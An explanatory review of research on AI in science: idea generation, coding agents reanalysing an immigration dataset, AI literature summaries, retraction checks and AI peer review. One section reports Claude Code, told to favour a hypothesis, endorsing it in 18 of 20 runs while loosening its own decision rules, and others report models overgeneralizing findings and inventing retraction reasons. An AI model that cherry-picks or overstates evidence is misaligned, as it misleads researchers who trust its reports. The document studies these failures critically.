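Having another AI choose the ideas would not have helped much. When Bao and colleagues asked three LLMs to rate the same ideas, none of the correlations with the scientists' ratings exceeded 0.35. OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research correctly picked which of two ideas the scientist had found more novel 43 percent of the time, a little worse than guessing. Bao and colleagues then trained a small model on the scientists' ratings, and its biology version was right 69 percent of the time. But these scientists liked ideas that resembled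 their own, so a tool that predicts their taste well might recommend what they would have done without it.

### One question, forty AI analyses

Scientists also use AI to decide how to test a hypothesis, but the evidence of homogenization is weaker there. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) repeated a well-known experiment that gave 73 teams of social scientists the same survey data and the same hypothesis, that immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams had made very different choices, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

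Alizadeh and colleagues gave the task to two coding agents, which are LLMs that can write and run programs without help. Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.5) each did it 20 times, with no memory of earlier runs. In each run, the agent planned the study, wrote the code, estimated the effects and wrote a conclusion. The researchers compared these runs with 20 of the human teams.

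They broke every statistical model down into 174 yes-or-no choices, such as whether it included a certain country or controlled for unemployment. The overlap between two models is the number of choices that are "yes" in both, divided by the number that are "yes" in at least one. An overlap of 1 means the models are identical.

| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical models per team or run | 16 | 53 | 18 |
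| Median overlap between two models in the group | about 0.45 | about 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Estimates that could be zero | 58.5% | 76.8% | 60.8% |
| Significant estimates for the hypothesis | 22.1% | 19.3% | 23.4% |
| Significant estimates against it | 19.4% | 3.8% | 15.8% |

Each Claude Code run produced three times as many models as a human team, and the models were as varied as the human ones. None of the agents' models was identical to any human model, but their estimates and conclusions mostly agreed with the human ones. Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs and Codex in 3 of 20, compared with 8 of 72 human teams. Some of this agreement could come from the agents finding the human results, which are public, because they could search the web.

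Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matched the methodological diversity of the human teams, but it did so mainly in the number of models it ran. Its models were much more alike than the human ones, with a median overlap of 0.70. A Claude Code model and a Codex model also typically overlapped more (0.55) than two human models did, even though the agents come from different companies.

This partly reflects a difference between variety within an analysis and variety across a field. An agent that tries 53 statistical models shows its user how much the answer depends on the choices it varied, but if every run explores the same options, a hundred users learn little more than one. For example, 5 of the 20 human teams included Eastern Europe, but only 3 of the 40 agent runs did. If immigration affected attitudes differently there, the agents would mostly have missed it, however many models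 they ran.

So AI can make research more varied in some ways and more uniform in others. The same tools widened the range of estimation methods and robustness checks, narrowed the range of countries and left the average estimate about the same. The effect also differed between two agents of the same generation.

### Same estimates, opposite conclusions

The more worrying result concerns what the agents concluded from their estimates. Alizadeh and colleagues first told each agent that it was a social scientist who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policy and who favored tougher immigration laws. The agents changed some of their methods, but the average estimates of both Claude Code and Codex hardly moved (from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations). Claude Code's supportive verdicts rose from 2 to 5 and Codex's from 3 to 4, which could easily be chance.

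In another 20 runs each, the agents had instructions to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fit the hypothesis. Claude Code now supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2. Yet the share of its estimates that significantly favored the hypothesis rose only from 18.7 to 26.0 percent, a difference within the margin of error. Codex barely changed, supporting the hypothesis in 5 runs instead of 3.

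Claude Code does very poorly on the measure of responsiveness introduced earlier. It accepted the hypothesis 90 percent of the time. If the data do not support the hypothesis, as most human teams concluded, its score could be at most 0.1, even if it always accepted well-supported hypotheses.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mostly to missing decision rules. A decision rule specifies in advance what would count as support, for example that at least four of six estimates must be negative and significant. Under the new prompt, 8 of Claude Code's 20 plans contained such a rule, down from 11 under the neutral prompt. Eighteen of the 20 runs supported the hypothesis, including at least 10 of the 12 without a rule. But at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule must also have supported it, whereas none of the 11 with a rule did under the neutral prompt. Missing rules therefore can't be the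 whole explanation, and a written rule does little if the agent can choose a convenient one or ignore it afterwards. Three runs loosened their criteria, and only 2 of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, compared with 10 under the neutral prompt.

The user had asked Claude Code to cherry-pick, so this experiment doesn't show that it would do so unprompted. Nobody gave the human teams the same instruction, and some of them might have followed it if asked. In the original experiment, the share of a team's results that favored the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions. Still, a referee who looked only at Claude Code's estimates would not have noticed any change.

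### Old ideas and long-open problems

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested newer models on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and struggle to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. The tasks all come from one organization, but this preference should worry any laboratory that asks a model to rank its own proposals against those of the staff.

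The evidence from mathematics seems different. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in a single year was four. In November an Anthropic employee, Levent Alpöge, proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models. AI does more than find counterexamples, which made up a fifth of the AI results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found a similar proportion in a batch of results that OpenAI released in October, with 78 counterexamples among 372 problems.

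AI models can solve famous problems by reusing old ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding his favorite technique in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The technique replaces one kind of geometric object with another borrowed from a different branch of mathematics. It was already in the literature, but nobody had applied it to these problems. No mathematician has time to try every known technique on every open problem, so a model that does so widens the set of approaches a field tests, even if it invents none of them.

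These successes don't test the choice of question, because people had already posed the problems. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI saying in August 2026 that the company's Astra model wasn't "posing interesting new conjectures". That may already be out of date, since Brown also mentioned failed attempts on other major problems and the Riemann hypothesis has since been solved. But choosing questions is a separate skill from answering them, and it may become the scarcer one. Tao (2026) warned that mathematicians are using up their supply of fruitful open problems. Anyone can generate new problems, but solving most of them would teach nothing.

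Failed attempts also waste little time or money in mathematics. OpenAI's model solved or partly solved fewer than a tenth of the roughly 4,000 problems it attempted, at a cost that Leech and colleagues put very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. Mathematicians, or in many cases a computer, can check a proof without collecting data, whereas a biologist who follows a bad suggestion may lose a year. OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs within four days.

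### More hypotheses than anyone can test

In most sciences, AI has reduced the work of generating hypotheses much faster than the work of running experiments. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average and that they put most of that time back into research. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk. These are the scientists' own impressions, and a longer list of ideas is not bad in itself. Codreanu and colleagues interpret the backlog as a sign that the bottleneck has moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and validation.

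A backlog of untested hypotheses can weaken error correction because new hypotheses compete with replications for the same laboratories and money. Suppose a field can run 100 tests a year and picks the most promising from 100 new hypotheses and 50 replications. If the two groups are equally promising on average, and equally spread out, the field will run about 33 replications. If AI then raises the number of new hypotheses to 1,000, and they are just as promising as before, the field will run only about 5. The projects it runs will be better on average, but it will check fewer of its published claims each year, so its mistakes will last longer.

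This would be the right decision if "promising" meant the full value to science. But researchers get little credit for replications, as Romero argued, so they would choose too few of them even without AI. Repetition among AI ideas would reduce the effect a little, because two laboratories that unknowingly test the same suggestion from the same model have accidentally run a replication, although this only helps if both publish.

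Positive results also become less trustworthy if the new hypotheses are less likely to be true. Suppose a test confirms 80 percent of true hypotheses and, by chance, 5 percent of false ones. If 25 of 100 hypotheses are true, the field gets 20 correct positive results and about 4 false ones, so 84 percent of its positive results are correct. If only 5 of the 100 are true, it gets 4 correct positive results and about 5 false ones, and the share that are correct drops to 46 percent. More of the published claims would then need correcting, with fewer replications to correct them.

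Screening the hypotheses first would avoid this if the screening were accurate. But the available judges are scientists, who favor familiar ideas, and LLMs, whose ratings agree only weakly with the scientists' ratings. Screening for plausibility would also tend to remove challenges to accepted claims, because those challenges look implausible to anyone who believes the claims. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists reported a tilt towards safer questions. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), an analysis of 207,000 research sessions, is consistent with this. According to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), scientists used Claude most for tasks it already did well, not for the problems they considered hardest.

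AI agents do better when a test is just a computation. Alizadeh and colleagues also asked their agents to reproduce 72 published estimates from the 2014 study behind the immigration debate. Working only from a description of the methods, Claude Code got the direction and statistical significance right for 69 percent of the estimates and Codex for 78 percent, but they almost never matched the exact numbers. The description omitted several decisions about how to handle the data. With the original code, both agents reproduced every estimate, and the comparison exposed a misprint in the published article, which gave one result two asterisks for significance when its figures justified only one.

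## Tests of AI summaries of the literature

Reproducing an estimate checks a single claim, but researchers usually want to know what a whole literature adds up to, and some now ask an AI system to read it for them. Whoever writes it, a literature summary takes five steps, and an error at any of them can make a contested finding look settled:

1. The system searches for relevant papers. If it cannot open the journal that published the failed replications, it will find only the original claim and the papers that support it.
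2. It selects the papers that count as evidence. If it includes papers that only repeat the claim in their introductions, one experiment can look like twenty.
3. It extracts the results. If it picks up a paper's headline result but not the later analysis that undermined it, a mixed study becomes a positive one.
4. It weighs the results. If it ignores the size and quality of the studies, several weak ones can outvote a strong one.
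5. It puts the conclusion into words. If "lowered blood pressure in 60 men" becomes "lowers blood pressure", the doubt disappears even when all the earlier steps went well.

Readers see only the finished text, so they often can't tell that anything went wrong.

### Which studies get in

Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, tested whether five AI tools could find the 102 articles covered by a published review that Schultz had led. The articles all mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. The tools ran their searches in July and August 2026. Codex found the most articles, 42, and the five tools together found 57.

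Most of the shortfall came from lack of access. With a university's library subscriptions, Codex found 82 articles instead of 42, and Claude Code found 79 instead of 15. What the tools missed varied with an article's age and publisher. Without that access, the five tools together found 78 percent of the articles published since 2020 but only 48 percent of those from 1995 to 2019. Claude Code initially found none of the 11 articles in the American Meteorological Society's journals, which are free to read after a year, because the society's website blocked its automated requests. The site did not block Codex, which found eight. So whether a summary mentions a failed replication could depend on whether the publisher's website lets the tool in.

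In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best of seven research agents found 21 percent of the papers experts cited, and three newer agents found at most 25 percent. A short summary could do without many of the papers experts cite, so these low figures are less alarming than they look. Al Kalbani's five tools found three of the four articles specifically about the Spanish plume.

AI-written reports can also omit relevant studies that the search found. *MetaSyn* (Xie, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written reports with 86 published meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of separate studies on one question. The best search method returned 200 articles per question, which included 92 percent of the human reviewers' studies that the researchers could match to the database. LLMs then read the titles and abstracts of those articles, but their reports listed only 48 to 51 percent of the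 human reviewers' studies. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 only the correct studies, it still listed only 48 percent.

The AI reports' conclusions had the same direction (positive, negative or mixed) as the published ones in 51 to 62 percent of cases, depending on the system. Better searching did not clearly help. These results are poor, but human reviewers can be wrong too. The human reviewers could also read full papers, while the simplest AI systems had only abstracts. GPT-5.4 is no longer among the strongest models, and *MetaSyn* is a benchmark, not a trial in which human and AI teams review the same new question side by side. Earlier evidence from health research was also mixed. Al Kalbani and colleagues cite a review of 37 studies of LLMs in systematic reviewing, which rated LLM use as promising in 54 percent of the studies, neutral in 24 percent and unpromising in 22 percent.

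### Accurate quotations, wrong emphasis

AI tools are better at extracting text than at judging its role. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave three tools all 102 articles and asked each tool for a database with a supporting quotation from every article. All 201 quotations from Codex and Claude Code appeared word for word in the articles. Google's NotebookLM, which answers from documents the user uploads, altered 7 of its 101.

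But the tools often classified passing mentions of the plume as substantial discussion. The published review classified 18 articles as discussing the plume substantially and 84 as mentioning it in passing. All three tools identified the 18, but Codex also counted 66 of the passing mentions as substantial discussion, NotebookLM 65 and Claude Code 34. Someone relying on Codex would believe that 84 articles, rather than 18, discussed the plume substantially. Checking the quotations would not reveal the mistake, because they were real.

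*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), which tested LLMs on papers about microbes and cancer, is more favorable to AI. But the models largely missed the contradictions that a human evaluator had found within papers, such as inconsistent descriptions of the mice in an experiment. These contradictions had little effect on the papers' reliability, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found others that the human had missed.

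### When the two largest studies are missing

Leaving out half the studies can do great harm if their findings contradict the rest, but does little harm if their findings are similar.

Suppose ten trials test whether a drug lowers blood pressure. Eight have 100 patients each, and each finds an average fall of 5 points. The other two have 2,000 patients each and find an average rise of 2 points. An AI summary leaves out the two large trials and reports that the drug consistently lowers blood pressure by about 5 points, which is accurate only for the eight small trials.

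A large trial's average depends less on chance, so a reviewer would normally give it more weight. Counting a fall as positive and weighting each trial by its number of patients gives

$$\frac{8\times 100\times 5 + 2\times 2000\times(-2)}{8\times 100 + 2\times 2000} = \frac{4000-8000}{4800} \approx -0.8$$

On this estimate, the drug raises blood pressure by 0.8 points. Mentioning the missing trials would not be enough to correct the summary. "Eight out of ten trials found a fall" is true but still suggests that the drug lowers blood pressure. A simple average of the ten results also suggests this, giving a fall of 3.6 points.

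Weighting by size assumes that all ten trials measure the same effect. If the drug works for some kinds of patients and not others, a reviewer might use a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ between trials and gives the small ones more influence. If half of each trial's patients took a placebo and individual changes in blood pressure have a standard deviation of 12 points, a common version of that model estimates that the drug lowers blood pressure by about 3 points. So two respectable methods give opposite answers about whether the drug helps or harms. A good summary would report that the large trials contradict the small ones and discuss possible reasons, such as small trials with disappointing results going unpublished.

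The summary also fails the test of responsiveness. It would read the same even if the two large trials, which contain 4,000 of the 4,800 patients, had instead found a fall of 10 points.

### How models weigh conflicting studies

*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) tested how well LLMs weigh evidence, separately from how well they find it. The researchers gave 24 LLMs the studies behind 100 reviews by Cochrane, an organization that synthesizes medical evidence. The models answered 284 questions about whether a treatment raised an outcome, lowered it or made no difference, or whether the effect was uncertain or the data insufficient. The most accurate model, DeepSeek V3, agreed with the Cochrane reviewers 62 percent of the time. It agreed 92 percent of the time when every study, read alone, supported the reviewers' answer,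 but only 41 percent when none did.

Polzak and colleagues conclude that LLMs lack skepticism towards weak studies. Their method probably exaggerates the drop in accuracy, because DeepSeek V3 also judged what each study pointed to. A study it misread could count as disagreeing with the reviewers and also lead it to the wrong answer. The 41 percent score is also better than it sounds, since a model that simply gave the answer most studies supported, by its own reading, would have scored zero on those questions.

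The models' tendency to understate uncertainty is harder to explain away. They did worst when the reviewers' answer was "uncertain effect", often choosing a more definite answer. Telling them to consider each study's design and grade its evidence did not solve the problem with conflicting studies. The models date from early 2025, so current ones may do better. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites similar findings outside science, where leading models often ignored contradictions between their sources and gave overconfident answers.

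Models can also give new evidence too much weight. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) tested LLMs on artificial sets of conflicting evidence. They followed the more recent evidence more consistently than they followed explicit information about reliability. If they treat studies the same way, their summaries would change quickly when new results came in, but a weak new study could displace a strong older one just because it is newer.

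### Retracted papers

A model should normally give retracted papers no weight, but it must first identify them. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open-weight LLMs the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles and asked whether each had been retracted. The articles had attracted a lot of public attention, and journals had retracted them well before the models' training data ended. Without web access, the models still answered "not retracted" for 82, 84 and 88 percent of the articles.

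Asking several models would have helped little. All three missed the same 125 of the 161 retractions, and Thelwall's counts imply an average correlation of about 0.65 between their misses. By the formula for correlated judges, the three models were equivalent to only about 1.3 independent ones.

The models wrongly reported a retraction only 28 times in almost 49,000 answers based on the titles and abstracts of articles that had not been retracted. But they often invented the reasons for a retraction, even when the article had been retracted. They also could not have worked out which articles deserved retraction. When Thelwall asked about "clear errors" in the methods of published articles, Gemma 3 reported them in at least 97 percent of the articles from every journal tested.

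Users who ask for a summary may not think to ask about retractions. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) cites an earlier study by Thelwall and colleagues in which ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 retracted or otherwise suspect papers. None of the reports mentioned the retractions or other concerns.

A system with web access can avoid these failures by checking whether a paper has been retracted, but an average score could easily hide a failure to check. *Dead Science Walking* proposes measuring the share of supporting citations that either are to unretracted papers or carry a warning about the retraction. It estimates that a system citing broadly would often score about 0.998 out of 1 simply because retractions are rare. The score becomes informative on disputed or fraud-prone topics, where retractions are concentrated.

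### How a cautious result becomes a general claim

In the largest test of wording, *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs with the original abstracts and articles. They checked whether each summary broadened a conclusion by dropping a limit on who or what the result applied to, changing the past tense to the present, or turning a finding into a recommendation. For example, one trial found that weekly doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option".

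Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalized conclusion of this kind. The number rose in the summaries, and for most models it rose further when the prompt told them not to introduce inaccuracies:

| Model | Generalized summaries, simple request | Generalized summaries, request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 of 100 | 93 of 100 |
| DeepSeek | 46 of 100 | 87 of 100 |
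| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 of 100 | 24 of 100 |

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, much as people told not to think of something tend to think of it, but they did not test this. Making the models' choice of words less random did reduce overgeneralization.

People exaggerate too, so Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The AI summaries had 4.85 times the odds of containing a generalized conclusion. If 40 percent of the human summaries had contained one, for instance, 76 percent of the AI summaries would have, or about twice as many. The comparison left out the Claude models, which overgeneralized least when summarizing abstracts. The experts were also writing for other experts, and the gap might have been smaller if the human summaries had come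 from university press offices.

Changes such as "was safe" to "is safe" modestly affect how broadly people read a result, even though many writers would treat them as a matter of style. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people, as well as ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, to rate how widely research conclusions applied. On a five-point scale, past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower than unqualified present-tense ones. Psychologists and biomedical researchers took the unqualified claims less broadly than laypeople did, which gives them some protection against overgeneralized summaries.

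Nobody seems to have repeated the 2025 summary test on models released in 2026. *Generics in science communication* gives a hint about ChatGPT-5, though it tested which sentence models picked from a list as the best way to report a result, not how they summarized papers. ChatGPT-5 picked the unqualified wording in 52 percent of its answers, compared with 6 percent for people. DeepSeek-V3.1 usually preferred "this study suggests", as most people did.

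Al Kalbani and colleagues found a related problem in newer models. They also had their tools write syntheses of the 102 articles, with instructions not to call anything a consensus unless the sources demonstrated it. NotebookLM still reported "absolute consensus" in the section on areas of agreement, and one of the two experts who rated the syntheses found all three tools unusually confident in that section. One synthesis described the plume as warm and moist, repeating an error found in several of the articles. The original definition describes warm, dry air above a moist layer, and the paper with the correct definition was among the tool's sources.

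The experts nonetheless found the syntheses largely accurate, rating them between 3.6 and 4.3 out of 5 for truthfulness. They were less impressed by the syntheses' insight. One expert clearly preferred Claude Code's synthesis and the other rated all three about the same, so the test gives little basis for ranking the tools.

### Answers that experts prefer

The best evidence in favor of AI summaries comes from OpenScholar, which Akari Asai and colleagues presented in *Nature* in February 2026. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) explains that the system retrieves relevant passages from 45 million open-access papers and writes an answer with citations that readers can check. The system also evaluates its own drafts. According to Nature Asia's Japanese press release, its answers were 6.1 percent more correct than GPT-4o's and 5.5 percent more correct than PaperQA2's, another system for synthesizing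 literature. Nature Asia (2026) reports in English that OpenScholar's answers were more helpful than experts' answers around 50 to 70 percent of the time.

Much of that preference seems to come from length. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* reports that OpenScholar's answers averaged 1,447 or 706 words, compared with 424 for the experts' answers, and that Asai and colleagues attribute the preference mainly to greater breadth and depth. A longer answer has more room for contrary studies, which would help error correction, but it can be more helpful overall and still weigh those studies badly. ChatGPT's answers, which covered less, beat the experts' only 31 percent of the time.

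OpenScholar shows that a system built for the task can match short answers written by experts. That is a lower standard than matching a published systematic review, and Asai and colleagues themselves say that such systems cannot fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature. OpenScholar also relies on open-access papers, so it has the same access problem that limited the searches for the Spanish plume.

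### Whether readers change their minds

All these tests evaluate the summaries or how people rate them. None measures whether researchers who rely on AI summaries update their beliefs more slowly when new evidence arrives. *LLM or Human?* (2026) studies readers, but it examines how they judge the quality and trustworthiness of human-written, AI-written and AI-edited abstracts rather than how they revise their beliefs.

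Overconfident summaries can be expected to slow updating even among readers who reason perfectly. Suppose the evidence justifies 80 percent confidence in a finding, but an overconfident summary leaves its reader 95 percent sure. Then a new study appears, with a result four times as likely if the finding is false as if it is true. By Bayes' rule, someone who started at 80 percent drops to 50 percent, but the summary's reader drops only to 83 percent. That reader would need a second, equally strong study to drop to 54 percent.

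AI summaries could also speed up correction. Polzak and colleagues note that a systematic review takes an average of 67 weeks, whereas an AI system can include a new study as soon as the system can find and read the study. If researchers ask the system again after each new result, they might learn of a failed replication long before the next human review appears.

An experiment could test whether readers of AI summaries resist all new evidence or only evidence against what they have just read. Researchers would read either an AI summary or an expert review of the same literature, state how confident they were in its main finding, and then receive a new study, chosen at random to support or contradict that finding.

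## AI reviewing in working conferences and journals

Conferences have run large experiments on AI in peer review, with real papers and thousands of reviewers. The experiments were urgent because many reviewers had started using AI before any organizer had tested it.

### How many reviews AI writes

The estimate that AI wrote 21 percent of the ICLR 2026 reviews comes from Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI text. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that the company's classifier labeled 15,899 reviews as fully AI-generated and detected at least some AI involvement in more than half of all the reviews.

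The classifier rarely mistakes purely human writing for AI writing. When Pangram ran it on reviews from ICLR 2022, written before ChatGPT existed, it labeled none of them as fully AI-generated. Reviews that a person wrote and an LLM polished are harder to classify. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a test by Rounak Saha and colleagues in which five detectors frequently labeled such reviews as AI-written. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 detectors and found it difficult to identify AI text in a single review.

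These errors could change the estimate substantially. Suppose a third of the ICLR reviews were written by humans and polished with AI. If the classifier labeled one in ten of those as fully AI-generated, the true share of fully AI-generated reviews would be about 18 percent, and if it labeled three in ten that way, the share would be 11 percent. But some reviewers may have edited AI text enough to escape detection, which would make the true share higher.

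Surveys usually produce higher figures because they count any use of AI. The publisher Frontiers surveyed 1,645 researchers in May and June 2025. According to *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace* (2025), 53 percent of reviewers used AI tools. NISO's *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026) puts the figure at 77 percent in China, 46 percent in Europe and 31 percent in North America. In a 2025 survey by the physics publisher IOP Publishing, 32 percent of respondents had used generative AI when reviewing. So AI use is common outside computer science too, but these surveys don't show how often AI supplied the judgment as well as the wording.

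Conferences also have far more papers to review. Between 2023 and 2026, submissions to ICML, another of the main machine-learning conferences, rose from 6,538 to 24,661. AAAI, a broader AI conference, received more than 30,000 initial submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. In a social media post, Hiemstra (2026) put submissions to ICLR 2027 at 60,000, which would be about three times as many as ICLR had under review for 2026. AAAI nearly tripled its committee to keep up, so its reviewers did not necessarily have more papers each, but more of them were probably inexperienced.

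### An AI review for every paper

AAAI responded with the first conference-wide trial of official AI reviews. All 22,977 papers that reached full review in the main track of AAAI-26, the 2026 conference, received one clearly labeled AI review alongside at least two human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, the organizers' account, says that the system wrote all the reviews in less than a day, at a cost of less than a dollar per paper. It worked in four steps:

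1. Software converted each PDF into text with marked-up equations and tables, which the model had often misread in early tests. The model received both versions.
2. OpenAI's GPT-5 examined the paper in five stages. These covered its story (whether the evidence supports the main claim), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. The model could run code to check calculations and search the web for related published work.
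3. The model combined its findings into a draft, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims, and revised it.
4. A second model looked for problems such as offensive language or clues to the authors' identities, and people inspected the reviews it flagged.

The organizers did not let the system score papers, recommend decisions or replace any human reviewers. Senior committee members could read the AI review when deciding which papers should advance to a second phase. Authors whose papers advanced could reply to the AI review.

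Authors and committee members then rated AI and human reviews from −2 to 2 on nine criteria. AI reviews did better on six criteria and worse on three. The table shows the five largest advantages and all three disadvantages.

| Criterion | Difference in average rating |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | AI better by 0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | AI better by 0.61 |
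| Suggesting improvements to presentation | AI better by 0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to research design | AI better by 0.49 |
| Thoroughness | AI better by 0.48 |
| Overemphasizing minor issues | AI worse by 0.38 |
| Making technical errors in the review | AI worse by 0.22 |
| Making wrong or unhelpful suggestions | AI worse by 0.11 |

Overall, 54 percent of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20 percent did not. In written comments, respondents most often complained that the AI reviews assessed novelty and significance poorly.

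The survey's design makes the size of these differences uncertain. Respondents chose whether to answer, and they knew which reviews came from AI. Authors supplied 65 percent of the responses about human reviews but only 29 percent of those about AI reviews. If authors judge reviews of their own papers more harshly than committee members do, this imbalance would lower the average for human reviews. The preference for AI was weaker among committee members than among authors.

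### Satisfaction and accuracy

Even a representative survey would measure satisfaction, not accuracy, because respondents can't mark a review down for missing a flaw they haven't noticed. Length can also raise ratings. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS 2022 in which evaluators preferred reviews that the researchers had padded without adding useful information. At AAAI-26, 49 percent of the committee members who responded thought the AI review had missed points a human would probably have caught, and 47 percent thought it had raised concerns a human would have struggled to catch. Both groups could be right, but a survey can't establish how important those points were.

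The AAAI team therefore tested error detection directly. They used an LLM to insert 783 errors, one at a time, into versions of 120 papers from the previous year's conference. The full system found 64 percent of the errors, compared with 43 percent for the same kind of review written from a single prompt. It did best on correctness (76 percent) and evaluations (75 percent) and worst on significance (45 percent). The significance stage caught 82 of the 154 errors of that kind, but the finished reviews mentioned only 69, apparently because the system lost some valid criticisms while condensing its findings.

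This planted-flaw test is better evidence about error correction than the survey, but it has gaps. Another LLM judged whether each review had found the error, the test compared the AI reviewer with a simpler AI system rather than with people, and the published results don't include a false-alarm rate. The pilot also can't show whether AI reviews improved AAAI's decisions, because every paper got one. Only 14 percent of the committee members who responded said the AI review had changed their evaluation.

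### Help before submission

AI feedback can also help authors correct errors before any referee sees the paper. In January 2026, ICML offered authors private feedback from Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which runs on Gemini models. Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues report in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* that the program covered about 4,500 papers and that 869 authors answered a survey about it. Among respondents whose papers contained theory, 35 percent said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Among those with experimental results, 31 percent said they had run new experiments because of the feedback.

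These answers are more persuasive than the 92 percent who said they would use the tool again, because an author who runs a new experiment has done more than express satisfaction. They are still reports from a self-selected minority, and some of the new experiments may have been unnecessary. NeurIPS 2026 and ICLR 2027 have since offered the tool too, according to *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026).

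If most authors use such a tool, AI reviews after submission will become less useful. Emi makes this point about authors who have already asked an LLM for comments and then receive the same obvious criticisms from a reviewer. Suppose a paper has ten flaws, a model finds six, and the author fixes them. A reviewer who uses the same model may then find almost nothing, because the model tends to miss the remaining four. The paper has improved, but the clean AI review adds little evidence that it is sound.

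### Do AI-assisted reviews favor AI-assisted papers?

Both authors and reviewers now use AI, so it matters whether AI-assisted reviewers prefer AI-assisted papers. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, investigated this with more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They estimated the share of AI text in each document from its word frequencies, and counted a paper or review as AI-assisted if the estimate exceeded 15 percent. At ICLR 2024 and 2025, the average ratings on a ten-point scale were:

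| | Other reviews | AI-assisted reviews | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other papers | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| AI-assisted papers | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

AI-assisted papers seem to gain an extra 0.38 points from AI-assisted reviewers, and adjusting for research area did not change this figure. But AI-assisted papers were also weaker on average, which could produce the same pattern without any favoritism.

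Suppose AI-assisted reviewers add half a point to every weak paper and nothing to strong ones, whether or not AI helped write them. If 80 percent of AI-assisted papers are weak, compared with 40 percent of other papers, AI-assisted papers will gain 0.4 points on average and other papers 0.2. This looks like favoritism, although the reviewers treat equally good papers equally. Statisticians call this confounding, because a third factor, paper quality, creates a misleading association between AI-assisted writing and higher scores.

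Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper. Among 10,945 papers with both AI-assisted and other reviews, the extra gain AI-assisted papers got from AI-assisted reviews fell from 0.38 points to 0.10, and the remaining gain could plausibly be due to chance. They also grouped papers by the score from one randomly chosen human review, which they left out of the comparison. AI-assisted reviews scored the weakest papers about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than other reviews did, but the gap disappeared for better papers. AI-assisted papers made up 6.2 percent of the weakest group and 2.2 percent of the strongest, so general leniency towards weak papers could explain much of the apparent favoritism towards AI-assisted ones.

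The study doesn't entirely rule out favoritism. Among papers of middling quality, one analysis found a significant extra gain of about half a point for AI-assisted papers. The comparison within papers did not confirm this gain, but it included only 131 AI-assisted papers in that range. A single review is also a noisy measure of quality, as the NeurIPS consistency experiments suggest, so each quality group still mixed better and worse papers.

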